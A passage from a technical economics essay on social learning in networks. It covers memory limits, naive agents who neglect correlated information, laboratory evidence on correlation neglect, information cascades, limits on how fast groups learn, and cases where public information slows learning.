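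She sees both averages, so she can solve for last period's state exactly. Her V is 0.667 and everyone else's is 0.821.

The advantage disappears if everyone's memory grows. Suppose everyone has memory m and earlier cohorts somehow knew the previous state exactly. With σ² = 2, each average estimate is then one third of the state at that time plus two thirds of ρ times the state before it. To recover last period's state, an agent has to match coefficients:

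- She multiplies the latest average by 3. This gives last period's state, plus 2ρ times the state one period earlier.
- She removes that extra term by subtracting 6ρ times the previous average, but this leaves −4ρ² times a still older state.
- She removes the new term by adding 12ρ² times the average before that, which leaves 8ρ³ times the next older state.

Each step leaves an older state to remove. When she reaches the oldest estimate she can see, she has no earlier one to cancel the last term, which is ρσ² raised to the power m times the state m + 1 periods ago. So for any finite m she cannot know last period's state exactly, and a society with equal signals cannot stay close to perfect learning. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the same point.

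The agent does best by removing only part of the old information. With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, if all earlier cohorts knew the previous state, her aggregation error would be 0.444 with m = 1 and 0.340 with m = 2. Even with an unlimited memory of past estimates, a Kalman filter would leave an error of 0.307. The weights she needs for exact recovery grow without limit because ρσ² is above 1. If ρσ² were below 1, each leftover term would be smaller than the one before, and a long memory could bring the error close to zero.

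In equilibrium, earlier cohorts don't know the previous state exactly, so the calculation has to allow for their errors. When everyone has m = 2 instead of m = 1, the aggregation error in a very large complete network settles near 0.244 instead of 0.484, and V falls from 0.821 to 0.749. Agents with the longer memory put a weight of about 1.8 on the latest average and −0.8 on ρ times the one before, so they anti-imitate the older average even though all signals are equally good.

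Full recall from a starting date removes the problem on a complete network. The first cohort publishes its private signals, and everyone in the second cohort computes the same forecast from them. The third cohort has seen the same signals, so it can compute that forecast, subtract it from the second cohort's estimates, and recover the second cohort's signals. Every later cohort can repeat the calculation, so the results are the same as with one remembered number. With a finite memory, this works only until the first cohort's estimates are no longer visible. For example, with m = 2 in a very large network, the second and third cohorts learn last period's state exactly, but the fourth does not.

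The article calls the limit on memory a technical convenience with "little substantive content", because m can be arbitrarily large. That is fair for the result on unequal signals, which holds with a memory of one period. But for equal signals on a complete network, the failure described in Proposition 2, which assumes m = 1, persists for any finite m and disappears only with full recall.

Full recall works on the complete network only because everyone can reconstruct exactly what her neighbors knew. In the media example, the public cannot do this because the outlets rely on announcements from a source that the public never sees. Suppose the state is a random walk, there are 1,000 outlets with σ² = 2, and a member of the public remembers every estimate since the outlets began. In the first period, the outlets have no old announcement to use, so they publish their own signals, and her aggregation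 error is only 0.002. But she has to infer each later announcement from noisy averages, and each subtraction magnifies the errors from the one before. Her aggregation error rises to 0.010, 0.038, 0.114 and 0.226 in the next four periods and then levels off at about one third, compared with 0.445 if she remembered only one period.

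## Agents who ignore shared information, and what people do

To subtract old information, an agent must know how much of it her neighbors' estimates share. Dasaratha and colleagues compare rational agents with naive agents, who ignore this sharing. A naive agent believes each neighbor's estimate is just that neighbor's private signal. She knows how precise everyone's signals are and calculates correctly, but she treats her neighbors' errors as independent even though they all draw on the same past information. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin introduced this kind of agent in 2010, in a model where people act one after another.

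### Too much trust in the average

When all signals are equally good, a naive agent in a complete network takes the plain average of her neighbors' estimates, as a rational agent does, but she trusts it too much. With d neighbors, she thinks the average has an error variance of σ²/d. With very many neighbors, she thinks she knows last period's state exactly, so she treats the forecast's error variance as 1 and puts a weight of w = 1/(1 + σ²) on her private signal.

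If everyone in a very large network does this, the aggregation error depends on w in the same way as for rational agents:

κ² = (1 − w)²(ρ²κ² + 1), or κ² = (1 − w)² / (1 − ρ²(1 − w)²)

With σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, w is 1/3 and κ² is 0.694, compared with 0.484 for rational agents. Adding the noise in a person's own signal, w²σ², gives an estimate error V of 0.917, compared with 0.821. The naive agent believes that her V is 0.667. (Dasaratha and colleagues print a closed form for κ² in their online appendix that would give 3 in this example. It omits ρ and contradicts the covariances derived in the same appendix, which lead to the equation above.)

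An infinite crowd of naive people therefore does hardly better than one person who has no neighbors but remembers all her past signals (V = 0.936). When signals are noisy and the state is persistent, the naive crowd does much worse than the lone person. With σ² = 100 and ρ = 1, V is 49.8 for the naive crowd, 9.5 for the lone person and 6.94 for a rational crowd.

Rational agents in the example give their own signals a weight of 0.41, which is less than would be best for the group, and naive agents give theirs only 0.33. If one naive agent learned how inaccurate the average was, she would raise her weight to 0.44, and her V would fall from 0.917 to 0.877.

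More neighbors can also make naive agents worse off. The table gives V in a complete network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, where each agent also sees the last estimate made at her own position. Dasaratha and colleagues don't report these values, but the values follow from their definitions.

| Neighbors | V, rational | V, naive | Naive weight on own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.57 |
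| 4 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.822 | 0.911 | 0.34 |
| no limit | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.33 |

Naive agents do best with four neighbors. Beyond that, each additional neighbor makes them more confident in the average, but the average still contains the old information that all the estimates share.

### Unequal signals do not help them

A naive agent gives less weight to neighbors with poor signals, but the weight is always positive, so she cannot learn from a contrast between two groups. In the next table, half the agents in a very large complete network (group A) have a signal variance of 2, and the other half (group B) have the variance in the left column.

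| B's signal variance | V in A and B, rational | V in A and B, naive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 and 0.800 | 0.975 and 1.244 |
| 3 | 0.667 and 0.750 | 0.959 and 1.120 |
| 2 | 0.821 and 0.821 | 0.917 and 0.917 |
| 1.5 | 0.667 and 0.600 | 0.876 and 0.769 |

When B's signals worsen from 2 to 3, both groups of rational agents gain and both groups of naive agents lose. Over this range, naive agents respond to information as common sense would suggest, and better signals for some people help everybody. (Even here there is an exception. If B's signals are nearly useless, improving them until their variance is about 5.5 slightly hurts group A, because naive observers start paying attention to people who mostly repeat old news.)

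Proposition 3 of the article extends the negative result to every network and to any rule with nonnegative weights on neighbors, even if those weights are not a best reply to anything. If all signal variances stay above some positive number and nobody's weight on her own signal exceeds some limit below 1, then there is a positive number ε such that no agent's long-run aggregation error falls below ε, however large the network. This is because, as explained earlier, positive weights cannot cancel old information.

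When observation is mutual, naive agents automatically satisfy the limit on private weights, because everyone they observe relies to some extent on at least one neighbor.

### Why the same rule works when the state is fixed

Naive averaging can work very well if the state never changes. Suppose the first cohort publishes its private signals and the second cohort averages them. In a large complete network, the second cohort learns the truth, and later cohorts only have to repeat it. These later cohorts misunderstand where their neighbors' estimates come from, but this does no harm because the old information is still correct. In less regular networks, averaging also leads to the truth if the influence condition from DeGroot's model holds.

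This success depends on the state being exactly fixed. Suppose that ρ = 1 and that the state changes by a random amount with variance s each period, instead of 1. The naive recursion then gives

κ² = σ⁴ / (s + 2σ²)

As s becomes very small, this approaches σ²/2, not zero. With σ² = 2 and s = 0.01, an infinite naive crowd has an aggregation error of 0.998, compared with 0.094 for a rational crowd with equal signals. The naive agents think they know last period's state exactly and think the state hardly moves, so they put a weight of only 0.005 on their new signals. Their average takes a couple of hundred periods to absorb a change. If the crowd starts out knowing the truth, the aggregation error takes about 70 periods to reach half its final size.

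### Do people use what others know?

In many laboratory experiments on social learning, participants take turns guessing which of two possible states is true. Each participant has a private signal and sees some earlier guesses. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments to work out when a participant would have done better by going against her own signal. A rational person should do so whenever the signal is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against the signal were above 2 to 1.

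Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that Weizsäcker had overstated the bias. He had estimated signal quality from the sample, but participants had been told the true quality. Using the true quality and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, they found that the average person contradicted her signal once the odds against it reached about 1.6 to 1. Participants earned 87 percent of the possible payoff when following others was best and 93 percent when following their own signal was best.

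People in these experiments trust themselves too much, the opposite of the naive agent's mistake. In the changing-state model, a little of this bias would help everyone in the long run. But the experiments give little evidence on whether people can separate new information from old.

### Do they subtract what others share?

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested directly whether people subtract shared information, with 234 participants at the University of Bonn. Four computers each produced a noisy signal about an unknown number. In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw these four signals. The other saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because three intermediaries had each averaged the first computer's signal with one of the others. The participants knew this and had to pass a test on it before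 starting.

They could recover the original signals by doubling each intermediary's report and subtracting 12. Averaging these with the first computer's signal puts a weight of 1/2 on each intermediary and −1/2 on the first computer, so the correct answer requires anti-imitation. Someone who averaged the four messages would answer 9.88. The median answer was 9.1 in this group and 8 in the group that saw the separate signals. Answers differed significantly between the groups in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks.

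Most people either solved the problem or ignored the overlap almost completely. On a scale where 0 means a correct answer and 1 means taking all the messages at face value, the median was 0.68. It was 0.65 when Enke and Zimmermann tripled the stakes.

Neglect disappeared in a simpler version with two computers and one intermediary. But there the intermediary's report was already the best estimate, so participants only had to ignore the first computer and never needed a negative weight. More encouragingly, the vast majority of participants answered correctly after working with both the overlapping messages and the separate signals, which drew their attention to the overlap.

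The strength of the correlation may also matter. In the laboratory experiments in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019), participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals and undervalued weakly correlated ones. In the large complete network with σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.59 if they are rational and 0.76 if they are naive, and both would probably count as moderate or strong.

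### When the subtraction takes several steps

The intermediaries in Bonn were machines that followed a known rule. Learning from other people is harder. Eyster and Rabin (2013) proved in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful* that in most natural patterns of observation, rational people must anti-imitate some of those they observe. The main exception is when people act one at a time and everyone sees all earlier actions.

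Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, compared the two situations with 168 students at University College London. Each student received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and had to enter the sum of her number and those of everyone who had moved before her. She saw all earlier entries but not the numbers behind them. She could earn up to £24 and lost 25 pence for each unit of error.

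In single file, each student only had to add her number to the last entry. About three quarters of entries followed this rule. Students earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own numbers.

In the other treatment, four students moved at a time, for six periods. Subtraction first matters in the third period. Each of the four entries from the second period should already contain all four numbers from the first. Adding up those entries counts the first period's numbers four times, so a student should subtract three times the sum of the first period's entries. In the third period, 35 percent of entries followed the equilibrium rule, and in the next three periods only about 10 percent did.

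The right answer in the last period was usually between 10 and 70 in absolute value, but the average entry was above 600. Students earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 if they had ignored everyone else.

A few people who subtract correctly can't correct such a group's errors, and they may not even do better themselves. In one game, a student in the last period applied the equilibrium rule perfectly and entered −2,046, when the right answer was −2. The rule works only if everyone earlier has subtracted too, and many had not. Another student in the same period relied mostly on her own number and entered −34, four away from the right answer.

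Students who ignored the overlap produced such extreme estimates because they were adding up entries and counted some numbers many times. Naive agents in the changing-state model take a weighted average instead, so their estimates lag behind the state but do not become as extreme.

### Larger neighborhoods

Dasaratha and He (2019) tested how network density affects group accuracy in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*. They recruited 1,040 people on an online labor platform and put them in sequences of 40. Each person guessed which of two states was true after seeing a private signal and some earlier guesses. People saw each predecessor's guess with probability 1/4 in sparse networks and 3/4 in dense networks. There were 130 sequences of each kind.

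A private signal alone gives the right answer 69.15 percent of the time. The last eight people in a sequence beat that rate by 8.73 percentage points in the sparse networks and by only 4.12 points in the dense ones. Rational learners could not produce this difference. Dasaratha and He calculated that the 33rd rational person in a dense network would be right at least 96.8 percent of the time, so a sparse network could do at most 3.2 points better. Naive learners would be right about 88 percent of the time in sparse networks and 78 percent in dense ones.

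To check that shared information was the cause, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment with 624 people. The first 32 people in each sequence saw no one else's guesses, so their own guesses were independent given the state. Later participants now did better when they saw many guesses (right 72.5 percent of the time) than when they saw few (68.2 percent).

The result matches the changing-state calculation above, in which naive agents do worse in large groups than in small ones. But participants were not fully naive. In the main experiment, they went against their own signals only 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. This fits the self-trust found in the pooled experiments.

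Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri found similar evidence in a field experiment. According to Dasaratha and He, participants interacted repeatedly with the same neighbors and failed to account for repeated information. Eyster and colleagues report that a model in which everyone uses a version of DeGroot's rule fits the experiment's data better than any model in which some people are rational.

### If only some people subtract

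The predicted benefit of unequal signals may therefore fail to appear, or may reach only a few people, depending on what the others do. Suppose everyone is naive in the very large complete network where half the people (group A) have a signal variance of 2 and half (group B) have 3. Group A's V is 0.959. Then one member of A learns how the others form their estimates. Naive agents put the same weights on their signals as people who know last period's state, so she can use the same formula as in a rational society, nine times A's average minus eight times B's. This gives her last period's state exactly, and her V falls to 0.667.

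This still works if many people subtract, as long as they make up the same share of each group. If that share is 35 percent, members of A who subtract have a V of 0.667, and the naive members have 0.879. Most of the gain goes to the people who subtract, but the naive members also benefit a little because some of the estimates they average have become more accurate.

The calculation assumes that naive people with poor signals rely on others more, in exactly the proportion that the precision rule requires. If people with good and bad signals relied on others equally, subtraction would not work. It also assumes that the person who subtracts knows the rule the others follow, and the student who entered −2,046 did not know it.

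The experiments in Bonn, in London and online do not settle how people would behave in the changing-state model. In each experiment, everyone's signals were equally precise, so nobody had a reason to subtract the estimates of less well-informed neighbors, and the information people had to combine never went out of date.

Dasaratha and colleagues explain in their online appendix how to test the model with data on a changing state, such as a country's output, which forecasters estimate now and statisticians measure later. A researcher would regress each person's estimate on the neighbors' previous estimates and the true state. The coefficients are the weights the person uses. Rational forecasters with many neighbors would put negative weights on the less well-informed ones, while naive forecasters would put positive weights on everyone. If the records of past estimates contain errors, an ordinary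 regression would give biased weights, and the researcher would need a correction, such as using still earlier estimates as instruments.

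## How information is lost when the state does not change

Rational people with equally good signals can waste nearly all of them when learning about a fixed truth, even though old information about it never goes out of date. Sometimes the reason is shared information that an observer cannot see, as in the changing-state model. In other cases everyone can see everyone else, and the loss has a different cause.

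### Shared sources that an observer cannot see

Suppose four people take turns estimating a fixed number, each with a private signal of variance σ². Person 1 publishes her signal. Persons 2 and 3 both see it, and each publishes the average of it and her own signal. Person 4 sees their estimates but not person 1's. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026) calls this network a diamond.

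Person 4 can combine the two estimates most accurately by averaging them. The average puts a weight of 1/2 on person 1's signal and 1/4 on each of the other two signals, so its error variance is (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16)σ², or 3σ²/8. The average is therefore as accurate as 8/3 independent signals, although it combines three. With her own signal, person 4 has the equivalent of 11/3 independent signals instead of 4.

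In the shield network, person 4 also sees person 1's estimate. She can put a weight of 2/3 on each of the two later estimates and −1/3 on the first, which gives all three signals a weight of 1/3. She loses no information, but only because she anti-imitates person 1 by putting a negative weight on that estimate.

In Dasaratha and He's model, the state has two possible values, and private signals are normal with a mean of 1 in one state and −1 in the other. People act one at a time, and each publishes the probability she assigns to each state. On any network, a rational person's belief has the same distribution as if she had seen only some number r of independent signals. Dasaratha and He use r, which need not be a whole number, to measure accuracy. Someone with a higher r does at least as well in any decision. In a model where the state is a fixed number and signals are normal, r is the precision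 of her estimate multiplied by σ². The diamond and the shield give the same r in both models.

The loss can be much larger than in the diamond. If a very large crowd replaces persons 2 and 3, and everyone in it has seen person 1's estimate, the average of the crowd's estimates is half the truth and half person 1's signal. Its error is half the error in her signal and has a quarter of the variance, so the crowd is worth four signals. A crowd of n people is worth 4n/(n + 1) signals, which is 3.64 for ten people and 3.996 for a thousand. If the thousand had never seen person 1's estimate, they would be worth a thousand signals.

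### Two signals per generation

Now let people arrive in generations of n, and let each person see everyone in the previous generation and nobody earlier. Suppose that what one generation learns from its predecessors is worth R signals. Each member then puts a weight of 1/(R + 1) on her own signal and the rest on the shared information. The next generation averages these estimates, and what it learns is worth

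next R = (R + 1)² / (R + 1/n)

In a very large generation, this is R + 2 + 1/R. For any n, the gain approaches 2 − 1/n signals per generation as R grows, the long-run rate that Dasaratha and He prove. With 100 people in each generation, the second generation learns 100 signals' worth, because the first published its raw signals. The 51st generation has 5,000 predecessors but learns only about 198 signals' worth from them.

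The changing-state model follows the same formula. An infinite crowd forecasts as well as one person who receives 2 + K/σ² signals a period, where K is the variance of the forecast error. Information worth R signals has an error variance of σ²/R, so K/σ² equals 1/R. When the state is fixed, K falls toward zero as knowledge accumulates, and the crowd's gain falls toward two signals a period. When the state changes, K cannot fall below 1, so the gain stays above two signals, but each change makes some of the accumulated knowledge obsolete. People therefore learn a fixed state slowly, but keep making errors of the same size forever when the state changes.

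Less overlap between neighborhoods does not help much in the long run. Dasaratha and He consider networks in which everyone sees d members of the previous generation and any two people in a generation share exactly c of them. In the long run each generation adds

1 + (d² − d) / (d² − d + c)

signals. More observations raise this number and more overlap lowers it, but it always stays below 2. For example, in generations of 57, each person can see eight others in such a way that any two people share only one neighbor. The gain is 1.98 signals, exactly what it would be if everyone saw all 57. Different neighbors have themselves learned from overlapping sets of people, and after enough generations everyone's estimate contains the old signals in nearly the same proportions.

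Dasaratha and He also simulated irregular networks with 100 people per generation and randomly drawn neighbors. They drew a thousand networks for each number of neighbors, and nobody gained more than two signals' worth of information in any generation from the 40th onward. Whether some irregular pattern could let everyone gain more is still an open question.

Seeing further back helps, but even if people see everyone in the last L generations, each generation adds less than four signals' worth of information in the long run, however large L and the generation size n are. For very large n, Dasaratha and He's formula simplifies to 2 + 2cos(π/(L + 1)). This gives 2 signals when L is 1, 3 when L is 2, 3.41 when L is 3 and 3.92 when L is 10.

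The gain is small because observing older people removes one confound but creates another for the next generation. Suppose people see two generations back. The third generation sees the first and second, so it can subtract the first generation's information and recover every signal. The fourth generation sees the second and third but not the first, so it cannot subtract the first generation's information from the third's estimates. Only people who see all their predecessors avoid this problem.

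### What real networks lose

Dasaratha and He applied their measure to Facebook friendships at 100 American universities in September 2005. The networks had between 471 and 26,748 students, who had about 70 friends each on average. They put the students in random order, let each one see the beliefs of friends who came earlier, and calculated how well a rational student would do.

Students lost between 25 and 74 percent of all available signals, depending on the university. Part of this loss did not come from shared sources, because some signals could not reach a student through any chain of earlier friends. Students lost an average of 30 percent of the signals that could reach them. They lost less at universities where two friends of the same person were more likely to be friends with each other, because a student who is friends with her friends' friends can see the sources her friends share.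 Again, only the networks are data, and nobody measured what the students knew or believed.

Organizations can easily remove the confound. If a mentor explains how she reached her view, a newcomer learns one of the private signals behind the estimates he sees. One such signal is enough to remove the shared information, as it is on the complete network with a changing state. Each generation then learns every signal from earlier generations.

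Dividing workers into separate groups slows their own learning but helps an executive who sees all their estimates. Suppose 100 workers per generation see one another's last estimates, and the executive sees all of them. Workers and executives both gain information worth 1.99 signals per generation. If the workers are split into 50 pairs that don't communicate with other pairs, each worker gains only 1.5 signals per generation, but the executive gains 75, because the pairs' errors are independent.

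### When people see only choices

In all of these examples, people publish their exact beliefs, but often we see only what somebody chose, such as which of two restaurants she entered. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, began the study of this problem in 1992 with models in which people choose one after another.

Suppose the better restaurant is equally likely to be A or B, and each person has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Everyone sees all earlier choices, and a person whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A whatever her signal, because two signals for A outweigh one for B. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same decision. Everyone from then on chooses A, a pattern called an information cascade.

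If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The probability that a cascade settles on the worse restaurant is therefore 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 percent. Once a cascade starts, later people's signals don't affect what anyone does, however many there are.

Everyone in this example sees all earlier choices, so nobody has a hidden source. Information is lost because a choice between two options doesn't show how close the decision was. If the third person published her exact belief, the fourth could work out her signal, and the cascade would never start.

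Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that with two possible states, people eventually make the right choice if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be. Sooner or later somebody gets a signal that outweighs all the earlier choices. If the strength of signals is limited, learning can stop while the consensus is still wrong. Normally distributed signals have no such limit, because an extremely high reading makes the higher state almost certain.

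With three or more states, normal signals no longer guarantee learning, as Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*. Suppose the state is 1, 2 or 3. No normal signal can make anyone almost certain that the state is 2, because a very high reading points to 3 and a very low one to 1. If one action is best in states 1 and 3 and another is best in state 2, everyone may choose the first action forever, even when the state is 2. But if the first action is best only in state 1 and the second is best in states 2 and 3, extreme readings can overturn either mistake, and people eventually choose correctly. Kartik and colleagues conclude that people can learn to choose correctly as long as signals can rule out any wrong action, even if no signal can identify the right one.

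### Choosing again and again

People who receive a new signal about a fixed state every period will eventually learn the state on their own, but being in a group may not help them learn it faster. The probability that a lone person chooses wrongly in period t falls roughly in proportion to e^(−rt), where r is the speed of learning. If n people share all their signals, they learn n times as fast as one person.

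*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies people who see all of each other's past choices but not each other's signals. There are two states and finitely many actions, and each person chooses what looks best at the moment. With normal signals, a group of any size eventually makes mistakes more often than four people who share their signals.

Suppose the right action is H, but by bad luck everyone starts out choosing L. Each person's private signals increasingly favor H, but she switches to H only once they outweigh what she infers from everyone else's choice of L. That inference depends on how much evidence the others would need to switch. If they needed very strong evidence, she would learn little from their continued choice of L and would switch easily. If they needed only weak evidence, she would learn a lot from it and would be slow to switch. In equilibrium these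 two effects balance, and the evidence a person needs to switch grows in proportion to time.

For normal signals, the evidence needed to switch is (√n − 1)/(√n + 1) times what the true state would produce on average. In a group of 100 that share is 82 percent. So everyone can go on choosing L although each person's own signals, taken alone, would make her almost certain that H is right. Harel and colleagues call this rational groupthink. They find its probability by calculating how likely it is that nobody's evidence has reached the threshold. This limits the group's speed of learning to

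4n / (√n + 1)²

times that of a lone person. The limit is 1.78 for four people, 3.31 for 100 and 3.92 for 10,000.

The problem can begin in the second period. Harel and colleagues let the group grow while making each signal noisier, so that the group's signals in each period are together as informative as one signal of variance 1. For any given number of periods, everyone in a large enough group keeps following the majority of the first period. That majority is right with probability about 0.79. If people shared their signals, they would be right with probability 0.977 after four periods.

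The argument relies on everyone seeing everyone else's choices. Wanying Huang, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz extend the result to all strongly connected networks in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*. They also allow for patient people, who might choose badly today so that others reveal more tomorrow. They measure a signal's strength by the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds between two states. In any equilibrium, the speed of learning is at most twice the strength of the strongest possible signal. If signals are right 90 percent of the time, a network of any size learns at most 8.6 times as fast as one person.

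Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone can copy a neighbor's last choice, so in equilibrium she learns at least as fast as that neighbor. In a strongly connected network, everyone therefore learns at the same speed.
2. Suppose this speed were above the limit. The evidence in other people's choices would then grow faster than anyone's private evidence possibly could, and everyone would eventually ignore her own signals.
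3. Choices would then stop conveying any new information, so the evidence in them could not keep growing at that speed.

The changing-state model works in a similar way, because people who know the past well put less weight on new signals. Huang, Strack and Tamuz also cite a 1993 result by Xavier Vives on firms that learn about their costs from market prices. As prices become more informative, the firms respond less to their own information, so the informativeness of prices grows more slowly.

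Some people may learn faster than the limit if the network isn't strongly connected. For example, a person who observes many others, none of whom observe anybody, learns at a speed proportional to their number. But in every finite network somebody learns no faster than the limit.

### A limit that no planner can remove

These results assume that people do what is best for themselves, but the limit remains even if a planner tells everyone how to behave. *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proves that, for any network and any rules of behavior, at least one person's speed of learning stays below a bound that depends only on the private signals.

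Brandl proves the limit by contradiction, supposing that everyone learns faster. In a state g, everyone would then probably keep choosing the right action for g from some point on. Any later departure from that action would be a mistake, so the signals that cause departures must be extremely rare in g. One signal can change the odds between g and another state, f, only by a limited factor, so signal sequences that are rare enough in g must also be rare in f. There is therefore a positive probability that the state is f and everyone wrongly keeps choosing the action for g forever, which contradicts the assumption that everyone learns.

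This simple version of the proof gives the same kind of limit as for equilibria, which is twice the strength of the strongest signal. In a more careful version, the limit is the average strength of a signal in the true state. For signals that are right 90 percent of the time, this lowers the limit from 8.6 times the speed of a lone person to 3.4 times. For signals that are right 75 percent of the time, the new limit is about 3.8 times.

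Brandl also shows that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the lower limit if all signals are equally good, the group is large enough and the network is strongly connected. This answers the question Huang, Strack and Tamuz had left open about planners on complete networks. In a complete network, the planner tells people to follow their own signals when these clearly favor one state, and otherwise to copy the majority of the previous period. Most people's signals are usually clear, so the majority is almost always right. The rule is not an equilibrium, because each person would do better by always copying the majority. Nobody knows whether any equilibrium lets everyone learn faster than they would alone.

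So incentives may explain why people learn more slowly than the planner's group, but not why the planner's group doesn't learn n times as fast as one person. That happens because people can communicate only through their actions. An action that reveals an unexpected signal is often wrong, so a group that rarely makes mistakes can rarely reveal such signals. Brandl assumes that each state has only one best action. If each state had two equally good actions and signals had two values, people could reveal their signals by choosing between those actions, without choosing a worse one, and the group would learn as fast as if it shared all its signals.

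The planner does much better in the changing-state model than in Brandl's because people in the changing-state model publish numbers, so small differences in their weights can reveal new information with very little loss of accuracy.

### Incentives that silence people

People may also withhold information on purpose. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) studies a model in which each person receives one signal at the start and then repeatedly chooses between two actions while watching her neighbors. A large group almost certainly learns the right action if nobody observes more than some fixed number of people, and if everyone a person observes also observes her, either directly or through a short chain of others. Without these conditions, the group can fail to learn it.

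In one example from Mossel and colleagues, a king observes a large public, a small court and a regent, and the regent observes a large bureaucracy. Members of the public see only the king. In the equilibrium they construct, everyone in the public at first chooses action 0, whatever her signal. If anyone chose action 1, the king would choose action 1 forever, and the public would learn nothing more from him. People choose action 0 because the king will soon pass on what he has learned from the court and the regent. The public's signals never reach anyone else, so there is a fixed probability that everyone ends up wrong, however large the public is.

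Impatient people would ignore the threat, reveal their signals through their first choices, and almost certainly learn the truth, so patience makes the group worse off here. Mossel and colleagues could not prove that the king would carry out his threat, so it is not clear how robust the example is.

### Which losses unequal signals could repair

When signals are unequal, an observer can sometimes remove the influence of a hidden source by the subtraction described earlier. Suppose person 1 has a signal variance of 2 and a large crowd has seen her estimate. Half the people in the crowd have a signal variance of 2, and the other half have a variance of 4. Four times the first half's average estimate minus three times the second half's then equals the truth exactly.

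The same method speeds up learning across generations. Dasaratha and He assume that all signals are equally good, but their model is easy to extend. In large generations where each person sees everyone in the previous one, the precision that each generation adds per person approaches

arithmetic mean of the signals' precisions − harmonic mean of the signals' precisions

This difference is zero only when all signals are equally precise. If half the people have a signal variance of 2 and half have 3, it is 5/12 − 2/5, or 1/60. The same 1/60 is why the aggregation error is about 60/n in the changing-state model. With 1,000 people per generation, each generation adds as much information as 35 signals of variance 2. If everyone had a variance of 2, each generation would add the equivalent of only two such signals.

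As in the changing-state model, this works well only if neighbors share the same hidden information, and two friends of the same person may not. Nobody has calculated how much unequal signals would help on the Facebook networks.

Differences in signal quality do not always prevent losses from coarse actions. The limits found by Huang, Strack and Tamuz and by Brandl hold even when some people have better signals than others, so no mixture of good and bad signals can make everyone's speed of learning grow with the size of the group. In a cascade, a person with a better signal may overturn the early choices. But if there is a limit on how strong signals can be, the evidence from earlier choices can still outweigh that person's signal, so a wrong cascade remains possible.

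In the changing-state model, signals of unequal quality achieve much of what a planner could. They would not help in the example of the king, because the public's choices do not reflect its signals, so observers could not extract those signals from the choices.

| Cause | How information is lost | Size of the loss | Could unequal signals remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | Neighbors' estimates share information that the observer cannot see | With a fixed state, a generation of any size eventually adds fewer than two signals if people see one generation back | Yes, if there are many neighbors of each kind and they share the same source |
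| Coarse actions | Choices do not show how strong people's evidence is | A wrong cascade can last forever; with repeated choices and normal signals, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who share signals | No, the limits on speed also hold for unequal signals |
| Incentives | People ignore what others could learn from them, or hide their signals | In the changing-state model with 600 people, σ² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, V is 0.821 instead of about 0.69 under a planner | Yes in the changing-state model, but not if people hide their signals |
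| Changing state | Correct old information becomes an error as the state moves | The error never goes away, and the crowd is worth only 2 + K/σ² signals a period | They remove the confound, but nobody can learn the latest change from neighbors |

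## Other models in which more information lowers welfare

Before Dasaratha and colleagues showed that one person's better signal can hurt everyone on a complete network, economists had several models in which extra information can do harm. The harm arises differently in each, and in some it is smaller than it first appears.

### Public news that crowds out private signals

In a simplified version of Xavier Vives's 1993 model from the previous section, many firms want to estimate the same fixed number, and each has one private signal with an error variance of 1. Every period, each firm acts on its best estimate, and everyone sees the average estimate plus noise of variance 0.1, much as a market price partly reflects the firms' beliefs.

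Let τ be the precision of everything that all firms know in common. A firm then puts a weight of 1/(1 + τ) on its own signal and the rest on the common information. Observers can subtract the common part from the average exactly, which leaves the true number multiplied by 1/(1 + τ), plus the noise. To recover the number they divide by that small weight, and this multiplies the noise variance by (1 + τ)². The common precision therefore grows by the rule

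next τ = τ + 10/(1 + τ)²

If the firms start with no common information, τ goes from 0 to 10 in one period. If a statistical agency first publishes its own estimate, with an error variance of 1, τ starts at 1 instead. Every firm gains in the first period, because its error variance falls from 1 to 0.5. But each firm now puts only half its weight on its own signal, so τ rises only to 3.5. In the second period the error variance is 0.222 with the agency's estimate and 0.091 without it. The firms that got the estimate remain less informed in every later period, although the gap slowly narrows.

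Manuel Amador and Pierre-Olivier Weill study a related model in *Learning from Private and Public Observation of Other's Actions* (2010). Every period, each person sees two noisy readings of the population's average action, one public and one private. They show that more public information always slows learning in the long run.

The same subtraction explains why. Suppose the private reading has precision a and the public one precision b. If people put weight w on their private information, the two readings add aw² and bw² to what they know about the truth. Over time, the private share of everyone's knowledge settles at a/(a + b), and so does w. Total precision then grows each period by

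(a + b) × a²/(a + b)² = a²/(a + b)

which falls as b rises. With a = 1, a public reading that is as good as the private one halves the long-run speed of learning. If everyone starts with one private signal of precision 1, people who get both readings are ahead for five periods and behind from the sixth. After 100 periods their precision is about 58, compared with 101 for people who never had the public reading. Whether they are worse off overall depends on how much the later periods matter to them.

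### Keeping a few people in the dark

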